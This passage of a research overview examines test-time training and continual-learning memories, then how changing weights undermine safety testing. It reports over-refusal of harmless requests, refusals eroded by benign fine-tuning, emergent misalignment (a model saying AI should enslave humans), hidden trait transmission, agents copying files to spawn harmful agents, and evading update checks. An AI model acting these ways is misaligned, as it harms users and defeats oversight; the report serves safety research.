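| More capability from the same training | A lead over transformers, at equal training cost, that holds or grows with size | TTT-E2E's loss is about 0.02 lower, but it trains more slowly on short texts |
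| Learning on the job | Success that keeps rising over months, by more than good notes can achieve | Small models that learned up to a few thousand pieces of text |

### What faster reading would save

Suppose that reading input makes up 40% of the cost of running a coding agent. If a new memory makes reading 2.7 times as fast, and cost falls in proportion to time, the new total is

$$0.6 + \frac{0.4}{2.7} \approx 0.75$$

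of the old one, a saving of about 25%. Even free reading would save only 40%.

A company that already uses a hybrid would save less. If its hybrid reads twice as fast as full attention, the total is already down to 0.8, and the new memory saves only about another 6%. Reusing saved prefixes also reduces the savings, because less of the bill then goes to reading. But the example keeps the cost of writing fixed, and writing after a long text might get cheaper too.

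The saving could be much larger for very long inputs. If reading accounts for 95% of a job's cost, NVIDIA's 35-fold speedup at 2 million tokens would cut the total cost by 92%. But the speedup is only useful if the model can still do the job, and TTT-E2E's poor needle scores at 128K tokens suggest it may struggle with any job that depends on exact details.

Cheaper contexts could also help labs train better agents. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, pointed out in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (June 2025) that an agent may have to work for two hours before anyone can tell whether it did a task correctly. Reinforcement learning needs many such attempts. A 25% saving would let a lab run about a third more of them for the same money, a useful but one-time gain.

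### How much past progress came from architecture

Researchers often express training improvements as a compute multiplier. A method with a multiplier of 10 matches an older method's results with a tenth of the training computation. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates a combined multiplier of about 22,000 for all improvements between 2012 and 2023, or growth of nearly threefold per year.

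Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace these gains to particular inventions. When they removed known improvements from a small transformer one at a time, most turned out to be worth less than a factor of two. They then compared transformers with LSTMs, the recurrent networks that transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much computation to reach a modest loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one, so the transformer's advantage grew with scale. Extending these trends to a large training run of 2023 gives:

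| Change | Multiplier | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Other improvements | 2.6 | 12% |
| All together | 3,360 | 100% |

The shares are calculated from logarithms because the multipliers multiply, so the transformer's share is ln 352 / ln 3,360.

This extrapolates far beyond the experiment, whose largest models had 29 million weights, and small errors in the trends would change the multipliers a lot. Ho and colleagues also reached a different conclusion when they analyzed published results. In their fits, changes in how fast models improve with scale contributed almost nothing.

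If Gundlach and colleagues are right, architectural progress comes in rare jumps, and the next jump could look unimpressive in small tests, so the modest gains from self-training memories are not a good reason to dismiss them. But TTT-E2E doesn't look like such a jump. In its main scaling series, which covers a nearly 600-fold range of training computation, its lead over full attention shrank and then roughly leveled off. The transformer's lead over the LSTM, by contrast, was already growing in far smaller models. There is no comparable series for Titans or Hope.

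The size of TTT-E2E's lead can also be converted into a rough multiplier. In the tests by Gundlach and colleagues, the part of the loss above 1.9 fell with computation to the power of 0.093. At 760 million weights, TTT-E2E's loss was 2.805, compared with 2.827 for the model without updates. On that curve, a transformer would need

$$\left(\frac{2.827 - 1.9}{2.805 - 1.9}\right)^{1/0.093} \approx 1.3$$

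times as much computation to catch up. The two groups used different data, so this is only an indication of size. At the rate that Ho and colleagues estimate, the field gains a factor of 1.3 in about three months. TTT-E2E currently gives up more than that by training 3.4 times more slowly at the same text length, though converting a finished transformer might avoid most of the slowdown.

Data may have mattered more than architecture since transformers took over. In September 2026, Patel and Han reported on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that they had trained small models with every combination of model recipe and dataset from 2019 to 2025. Better data gave a 12.0-fold gain, and better model recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain. The comparison starts with GPT-2, which is already a transformer, so it doesn't contradict Gundlach and colleagues. It also can't show the value of a memory for long texts, because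 every run used a context of 2,048 tokens.

Patel and Han add that model research may have helped mainly by making larger training runs possible, which a compute multiplier doesn't measure. By that standard, weight updates are so far a step backward, because they make training slower and less stable. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) also argues that data is important, but cites signs that architecture has started to contribute more, such as DeepSeek's adoption of a new form of attention. All these estimates are uncertain. According to Epoch AI, changing some of the assumptions could shift some estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

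### Why learning on the job could matter more

A compute multiplier is a poor measure of an ability that older systems lack. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) gives the example of Go, where scaling up DQN, an earlier game-playing system, to the level of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players, could have taken 1,000 times as much computation or more. For some abilities, the multiplier would be so large that it means very little. If learning on the job is one of them, comparisons of training loss would miss most of its value.

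Patel's June 2025 essay argues that such memory would change the pace of AI capabilities. He had spent over a hundred hours building language model tools to edit transcripts, choose clips and help write essays, and rated the models 5 out of 10 at these tasks. After he rewrote a bad paragraph and explained the problem, a model could make good suggestions for the rest of the session, but it then lost what it had learned about his taste. A human editor would have remembered it and built on it for months. Patel compares prompting to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes.

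He concluded that if AI progress stopped at that point, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear, even if companies collected more data on office tasks. He gave even odds that by 2032, AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does.

The effect could be very large because copies of a model could pool what they learn. A thousand copies that each work for a week collect about 19 years of experience. Patel argues that if one model could absorb all of this experience, it might in effect become a superintelligence without further algorithmic progress. This strongest version of the case requires much more than lasting memory. The updates from all the copies would have to combine without damaging one another. Many copies would also learn the same lessons. O'Neill and colleagues had trouble keeping twenty invented facts in one small model.

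The model would also have to learn from as few examples as people do. In a comment on the essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates that a human brain does about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, while the largest training runs would soon use 10²⁷, more than 3,000 times as many. If a model used both data and computation as efficiently as a person does, existing computers could make it vastly superhuman. Greenblatt takes this as a reason to expect AI to automate its own research before it learns that efficiently. He also thought that software agents in 2025 failed mostly because they were confused or bad at acting on their own, and less because they couldn't learn on the job.

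Only lasting weight changes would address Patel's complaint, and those have the weakest results so far. TTT layers, Titans and TTT-E2E make temporary changes, and ordinary models can already adapt within a session. Better temporary memory could still help if it made sessions long enough to cover weeks of work, but the model would then have to remember the details of that work.

### What founders and lab leaders expect

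Several new companies are trying to build models with this ability. One is Core Automation, founded by Jerry Tworek and Rohan Anil. Tworek led reinforcement learning work at OpenAI and believed in 2024 that it might produce human-level AI by 2025. Anil helped lead pretraining for Google's Gemini. In 机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026), a Chinese article based on an interview with the founders, Tworek says that models kept getting better at tasks researchers had defined in advance, but that these gains didn't fully carry over to the vague and changing problems of real users. Models can use new information flexibly in their context, but the space runs out, and the more lasting method of fine-tuning needs a lot of data and damages old abilities. Tworek wants an architecture that learns how to learn and keeps doing so after release.

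The outer loop in TTT-E2E already does a limited version of this, since it trains a model to learn well from the rest of one text. Extending it to months of work would be hard, because the training program would have to score each update by its effect on tasks that come much later.

Tworek and Anil don't insist on discarding the transformer. Anil says an architecture has no practical value if it runs badly on real hardware, which has been a problem for most deep memories. Core Automation also promises architectures that scale better than transformers, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*. Axios (2026) reports that the company was seeking up to $500 million in August 2026.

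Zuzanna Stamirowska, the chief executive of Pathway, makes a similar argument in *What Comes After Transformers?*, an interview with Lorica (2026). She says that transformers are "naturally ill-suited to dealing with time and learning from experience", and that retrieval and long contexts looked like bottlenecks when Pathway started this work. Pathway's main example is a version of Dragon Hatchling with 150 million weights, which the company has tested on ARC-AGI puzzles. A small model that does well on puzzles is interesting, but it is still far from a model that keeps getting better at a job for six months.

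Other founders are even more confident. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview about the company he and Javed founded. Sara Hooker of Adaption Labs told Fortune (2026) that most labs won't keep quadrupling the size of their models because "we're seeing saturation in the architecture". These founders know the field well, and they also need investors to believe that current models are running into limits. The money they raise shows how much investors value a solution, but it doesn't show that the companies have one.

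In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the CEO of Google DeepMind, said that an assistant should ideally change its model over time, but that this technique "has not been cracked yet" (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*). He thought human-level AI was five to ten years away and would probably need one or two more breakthroughs, possibly including continual learning and better memory. Later that year he shortened his estimate to two or three years, according to *'It's Soon'* (Kanchwala, 2026), although no lab had announced a solution to continual learning in between. Hassabis may know of unpublished progress, or he may have come to think that other improvements matter more.

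### How far models can get without it

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the opposing case on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. He said pretraining and reinforcement learning already give models broader knowledge than any person has, and models can pick up much of the rest from context. A million tokens can take a person days or weeks to read. In his view, training and learning from context "may just be enough" for a "country of geniuses in a data center", his phrase for very powerful AI. Anthropic was also working on continual learning, and he saw a good chance of solving it within a year or two.

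Amodei's best example is programming. A new employee may need six months to understand a codebase, while a model can read it into its context. Amodei said that unfamiliarity with the codebase was not a major complaint about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Patel replied that programming is unusual because the code itself serves as an external memory. So the disagreement depends largely on how much of what people learn at work is already written down, or could be. For example, a style guide can only partly capture an editor's sense of which jokes to keep.

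Amodei also said that longer contexts are an engineering problem, mainly of storing the cache. If a week of work takes a million tokens, six months would take about 26 million, and the 8-billion-weight Llama would need 3.4 terabytes to cache them all. Compressed caches like DeepSeek's would need less, and an agent can save most of that history as notes and load only what it needs. The difficulty with notes is deciding what to write down. Patel describes sessions in which Claude Code summarized its history, lost the reason for an optimization and then undid the optimization.

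Frequent retraining is another way to get lasting changes without a new architecture. The AI systems in *AI 2027*, a scenario of fast AI progress, get an extra round of fine-tuning every week at first and later every day, using more and more data from real work, according to a comment by one of its writers on Patel's June essay. Such a system could learn on the job even if Titans and TTT-E2E are never used outside research. Its developer would have to solve the forgetting problem, but could test each new version before release.

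The history of other alternatives to the transformer also suggests a modest effect. Matrix memories once looked like a replacement for attention, but today several large models use them in most layers and keep full attention for exact recall. A deeper memory that works well would probably also become one component of such models, alongside many other improvements, so its effect on overall progress would be hard to see.

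Models have improved very quickly without any announced change of this kind. ARC-AGI-3 gives a system unfamiliar interactive puzzles without instructions, so it has to work out the rules as it plays. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), humans could solve every puzzle when the test came out in March, while the best models scored under 1%. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) quotes ARC Prize's November results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models. Even the lower score is a large gain in working out unfamiliar rules within a session. It doesn't prove that a model can do this with fixed weights, because OpenAI doesn't publish the architectures of its leading models. The test also doesn't measure whether a model is better at its job after six months.

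### A gradual arrival

In a second essay, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) notes that labs spend money on practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He argues that if models were close to learning like people, they could pick up such skills at work and nobody would need to train them in advance. One reader replied on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that enough varied practice might teach models how to learn. This could be tested by checking whether models trained in more environments pick up an unfamiliar task faster, without further training.

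Patel doesn't expect a sudden breakthrough. In passages that readers quote, he predicts that labs will release something they call continual learning in 2026, but that matching human learning may take another five to ten years. He expects rivals to copy the first working version soon, which would keep any company from gaining a large lead. He also expects diminishing returns, because the first thousand copies of an AI consultant would learn much more than the next thousand.

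An *AI 2027* author put even odds on continual learning arriving by the end of 2028, four years earlier than Patel did. He agreed with much of Patel's reasoning but expected AI to speed up AI research first, so an invention due in 2032 at the normal pace would come sooner. In that case, better memory would be partly a result of faster progress. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) describes a similar path, in which AI systems become very good at research and then design a learning algorithm that needs far fewer examples.

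The Forethought essay also argues that models would at first be worse at improving an architecture invented by AI than at improving transformers. Current models understand transformers so well because people have written millions of articles, discussions and programs about them, and a new architecture would come without that material. Forethought calls this disadvantage a "paradigm tax" and expects it to slow progress without stopping it. A memory that learned well from a few examples would reduce the tax on every later architecture, but the tax would still apply to the first architecture with such a memory.

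## What changing weights would mean for safety testing and oversight

A safety test examines one version of a model. Testers might ask it for help with a cyberattack, count how often it refuses, and look for deception. The company then releases the same weights, so the results apply until the company releases a new version. If the weights keep changing after release, people use a model that nobody tested, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative explains in *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026).

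Temporary weight changes cause much less trouble for testing. In TTT layers, Titans and TTT-E2E, the fast weights at any point depend only on the text so far, so testers can treat that text as a long prompt and check how the model behaves after reading it. The test has to be long enough to trigger a weight update. TTT-E2E updates its weights only after every 1,024 tokens, so a one-line request with a short answer tests only the starting weights.

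Lasting weight changes make safety testing harder because they multiply the number of models to test. If a company releases an assistant to a million users and each copy learns from its own user, there will be a million different models a day later. A small test of 240 harmful requests, with answers of 500 tokens each, would take 120,000 tokens per copy. Kfir and Kfir assume that each user's conversations take 30,000 tokens a day, so daily testing would use four times as many tokens as the conversations. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, also conclude that retesting after every update is infeasible for general-purpose systems that learn separately from each user.

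The company could test a random sample instead. If it tests 3,000 copies and none fails, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of all copies would fail. But 0.1% of a million users is still 1,000 people, and the copies will have changed again by the next day.

### Harmless training can weaken refusals

Companies train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, but later training on harmless material can partly undo this. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained two chat models on Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers. They then gave the models 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 rate the responses. The share with the worst rating rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat.

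Training on only 100 harmless examples can make a model comply with harmful requests it used to refuse. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), the researchers picked the 100 examples that conflicted least with the model's safety training. Models complied with none of the test's harmful requests before training on these examples and more than 52% afterward.

An assistant that keeps learning would go through many rounds of training. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, taught models three harmless tasks in a row: writing code, summarizing German news and answering science questions. They used 5,000 examples per task and merged a LoRA adapter into the model after each task. Averaged over all six task orders, compliance with harmful requests rose from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama-3-8B and from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral-7B.

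The order of the updates mattered a lot. Llama's compliance rose only to 10.4% when the science questions came first, but it ended at an average of 47.7% when they came last. Testers who try an update on a fresh copy of the model therefore learn little about what it will do after several others.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also tried two remedies that mix 500 stored safety examples into each task. One trains the model on prewritten safe answers, and the other trains it to give the same probabilities as the original model. The table shows averages over three of the orders. The harmless requests look dangerous, so a model can refuse them by mistake.

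| Training | Llama: harmful requests answered | Llama: harmless requests refused | Mistral: harmful requests answered | Mistral: harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8% | 72.4% | 52.1% | 13.0% |
| Three tasks | 38.3% | 11.1% | 69.6% | 3.9% |
| Tasks and safe answers | 1.2% | 77.2% | 1.0% | 66.4% |
| Tasks and matching the original | 4.9% | 74.9% | 46.7% | 18.1% |

The three tasks made both models refuse fewer requests of every kind, including harmless ones that Llama had been far too cautious about. Training on safe answers makes the models refuse too much, especially Mistral. Matching the original model seems better for a model that has already passed its tests, because it keeps the behavior close to what the testers saw. But it also keeps the original's faults, so Mistral still answered almost half of the harmful requests.

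### Narrow training and broad bad behavior

Weaker refusals matter when a user asks for something harmful, but a model trained on a narrow task can also start to behave badly without such a request, which is called emergent misalignment. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The model then gave misaligned answers to 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions, for example saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

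Training on secure code didn't have this effect. Neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it, such as for teaching. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the apparent intent behind the answers matters as well as their content. This could be a problem for an assistant that learns from a job with bad incentives. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a forum post, compares this to people who bill by the hour and gradually become less honest about their time.

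Later studies found the effect less often. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. They also note that Betley and colleagues originally found a rate of only 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a 2025 study by Dickson found misaligned answers in 0.68% of cases across nine open models, compared with 0.07% without the training. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that the measured rate depends heavily on which model judges the answers and where the threshold is set, and that the cause is still disputed.

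The low rates in open models aren't very reassuring, because the two consistently affected models were among the largest, with 235 and 671 billion weights. Leading models may well be in the size range where the effect is strongest.

Schreiber and Goldstein found that stopping the training early often prevents misalignment. In five of seven affected runs, they could avoid it and keep at least 90% of the coding skill. Betley and colleagues had doubted that early stopping would work, because in a 32-billion-weight model the skill kept improving after misalignment appeared. But both groups saw the skill start to develop before misalignment appeared, so they disagree mainly about how much of the skill would be lost by stopping early. An assistant that learns for months has no natural stopping point, so a program would have to decide when to stop training on each new lesson.

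A more targeted remedy is to remove certain directions from the model's internal activations during training. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), this cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%. Removing the same directions from the weight updates had no effect, so restricting how weights change doesn't necessarily restrict how the model behaves.

### Whether fast weights would cause the same problems

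No safety tests of Titans, TTT-E2E or Hope appear to exist. The published TTT-E2E models are base models, so they had no refusals that weight changes could weaken.

The closest evidence comes from *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026). The researchers updated ordinary chat models with a few gradient steps on the user's prompt, let them answer, and then discarded the changes. Even with no added harmful examples, the share of harmful requests that got at least one harmful answer in ten tries rose from 4% to 17% on average. The two largest models, with 32 and 70 billion weights, stayed close to their original rates. The main test had only 50 requests, and the models had no outer-loop training to prepare them for the updates.

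Fast weights will probably behave differently from fine-tuned ones. Unlike fine-tuning, key-value binding doesn't teach a model to give certain answers. The fast weights may also be separate from the weights trained to produce refusals. *TTT in VLA Models* (2026), for example, gives a robot-control model a memory by adding a small network that changes separately for each input, while all the original weights stay fixed. TTT-E2E and In-Place TTT are closer to fine-tuning because they change the main network's MLPs.

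The outer loop could also help if a company ran its safety training with the updates switched on, because the model could then learn to keep refusing harmful requests after its fast weights had changed. Hybrids such as Kimi K3 were already trained in roughly this way, since their matrix memories also changed with every token during instruction tuning.

A small weight update is not necessarily safe. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* reports that emergent misalignment can arise from a rank-1 adapter, which changes a matrix by the product of two vectors, as a single write in linear attention does. The comparison is limited, because many training steps shaped those adapters to change the model's answers, while a write stores one token's value.

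### Same answers before an update, different answers after it

A test before an update can't guarantee good behavior after it. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, prove this for neural networks in general, and a tiny example shows why. Suppose each of two models multiplies its input by two weights. The first model's weights are 1 and 1, and the second's are 10 and 0.1. Both return every input unchanged, so no question could tell them apart. Now train both for one step to return 0 for the input 1, using half the squared error and a learning rate of 0.01:

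| Model | Weights before | Output before | Weights after | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 and 1 | 1 | 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Second | 10 and 0.1 | 1 | 9.999 and 0 | 0 |

Bakman and colleagues then built language models with this weakness on purpose. One of them, a version of Llama-3.2-3B, gave safe responses to 95.4% of the harmful requests in one test. After one gradient step on 32 harmless examples, it gave safe responses to 8.5%. The same step lowered the ordinary Llama model's rate from 97.5% to 97.3%.

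The researchers don't claim that such fragile models arise in normal training. Their result for the ordinary model is mildly reassuring, but it covers only one update. TTT-E2E makes 128 updates over a long text, and an assistant with lasting memory might make thousands.

### Absorbed text and deleted data

If an agent with lasting memory reads a web page full of false claims, it could carry those claims into unrelated work. If many copies of the agent share what they learn, one bad page could affect all of them.

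Filtering the text first would help but might miss some of it. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a misaligned version of GPT-4.1 wrote number sequences. The researchers removed sequences containing numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but training on the rest could still make a model misaligned. Most documents don't come from a misaligned model, but agents increasingly read text that other models wrote.

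Written notes are easier to check and correct than weights, and the Oxford group says nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights. For this reason, *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* favors research that would make text-based memory more competitive. However, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that notes carry a risk too, since an agent could easily copy its files to start new agents with the same harmful goals, without stealing any weights.

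Deleting personal data raises a similar problem. EU data protection law lets people demand that their data be erased in many cases, and the AI Act generally leaves that law unchanged, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. A company can delete a note or a user's whole adapter, but removing one fact from an adapter while keeping the rest is much harder.

Undoing the original write isn't enough to delete a stored value, because later writes may depend on it. In the earlier delta-rule example, the memory stored 2 under the key (1, 0) and then −1 under (0.6, 0.8), which left it at (0.68, −1.76). Subtracting the first write, (2, 0), gives (−1.32, −1.76). The second key now returns −2.2 instead of −1, and someone who knew both keys and the right answer could work out from the error that the deleted value was 2. An additive memory avoids this problem because its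 writes don't depend on one another.

A model that can't answer questions about some data may still contain traces of it. O'Neill and colleagues' models kept traces of invented facts that they could no longer answer questions about. Bakman and colleagues cite earlier work in which erased information came back after a model trained on related material. The surest way to remove data is to return to a copy of the model from before it saw the data and repeat all the later training without it, which requires keeping the other texts used in that training.

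### Containing and retesting the changes

Weight changes have practical advantages for oversight. If only certain modules can change, a program can save them before each session, compare them afterwards and restore the old version if something goes wrong. Antonelli and colleagues built a simple check that compares how likely harmful answers are before and after an update. In tests on four models, it flagged every update made from harmful examples and at most 2% of those made from harmless ones. They expect that someone who knew how the check worked could evade it.

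The Oxford group suggests retesting a model once it drifts past a set limit, logging what it learns, and using separate components for safety and learning. Separating them may be difficult, since *SafeTune* (2026) cites evidence that safety and capability updates can't be cleanly separated.

The group also hopes that a program could inspect the internal mechanisms behind refusal after every update, which would be much less work than asking thousands of questions. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's results count against the simplest version of this idea. They measured how closely a direction linked to refusal matched the one in the original Mistral model, on a scale where 1 means no change. The similarity was 0.74 after ordinary training on the three tasks and 0.72 after training with safe answers. Yet the first model answered 69.6% of harmful requests and the second only 1.0%. This measure would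 not have revealed that difference, though a better understanding of the mechanism might lead to a more useful one.

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing how a system develops over time. Before release, testers would run copies through long simulated use, pausing the learning at intervals to measure what had changed. The pauses would also keep the model from learning from the test itself. But small differences between users could grow in unpredictable ways, and real use might lead to behavior that never appeared in the simulation. The researchers therefore also suggest controls that can pause or reverse learning after release.

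Developers could also give up separate learning for each user and instead retrain one shared model often, testing it before each release. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls a similar arrangement plausible for the systems that are hardest to control. Frequent retraining could also improve safety, because developers might correct bad behavior soon after it appears.

### Rules for systems that keep learning

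The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to undergo a conformity assessment, which checks that they meet the Act's requirements. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. For systems that keep learning after release, a change doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation (*Article 43.4*, reproduced by myctrl.tools). The European Commission's *Recital 128* adds that the original assessment must have covered the change.

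A memory that follows a fixed update rule and resets after each session should fit this exception fairly easily. Lasting personal memory is a harder case, because the provider can plan the update rule but not what each copy will learn. The exception refers to changes in the system "and its performance", which suggests that describing the rule alone wouldn't be enough. A provider might have to set limits on performance and show that the system stays within them as it updates.

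Article 15 requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which a system learns from its own biased outputs. For example, a hiring system that learned from its own past rejections could make an early bias worse.

The July 2026 amendments to the Act postponed these duties until December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A general assistant isn't automatically high-risk. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) notes that a system can become high-risk when someone uses it for a new purpose, and that the intended purpose of general-purpose models and agents is harder to define.

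Companies also set their own rules for retesting. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 called for a new full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective training compute, or after six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. Such a rule suits a single model that a company improves in steps, but it would be too coarse for a million personal copies that each change their own weights, since Llama-3-8B became several times more likely to answer harmful requests after three small training tasks.
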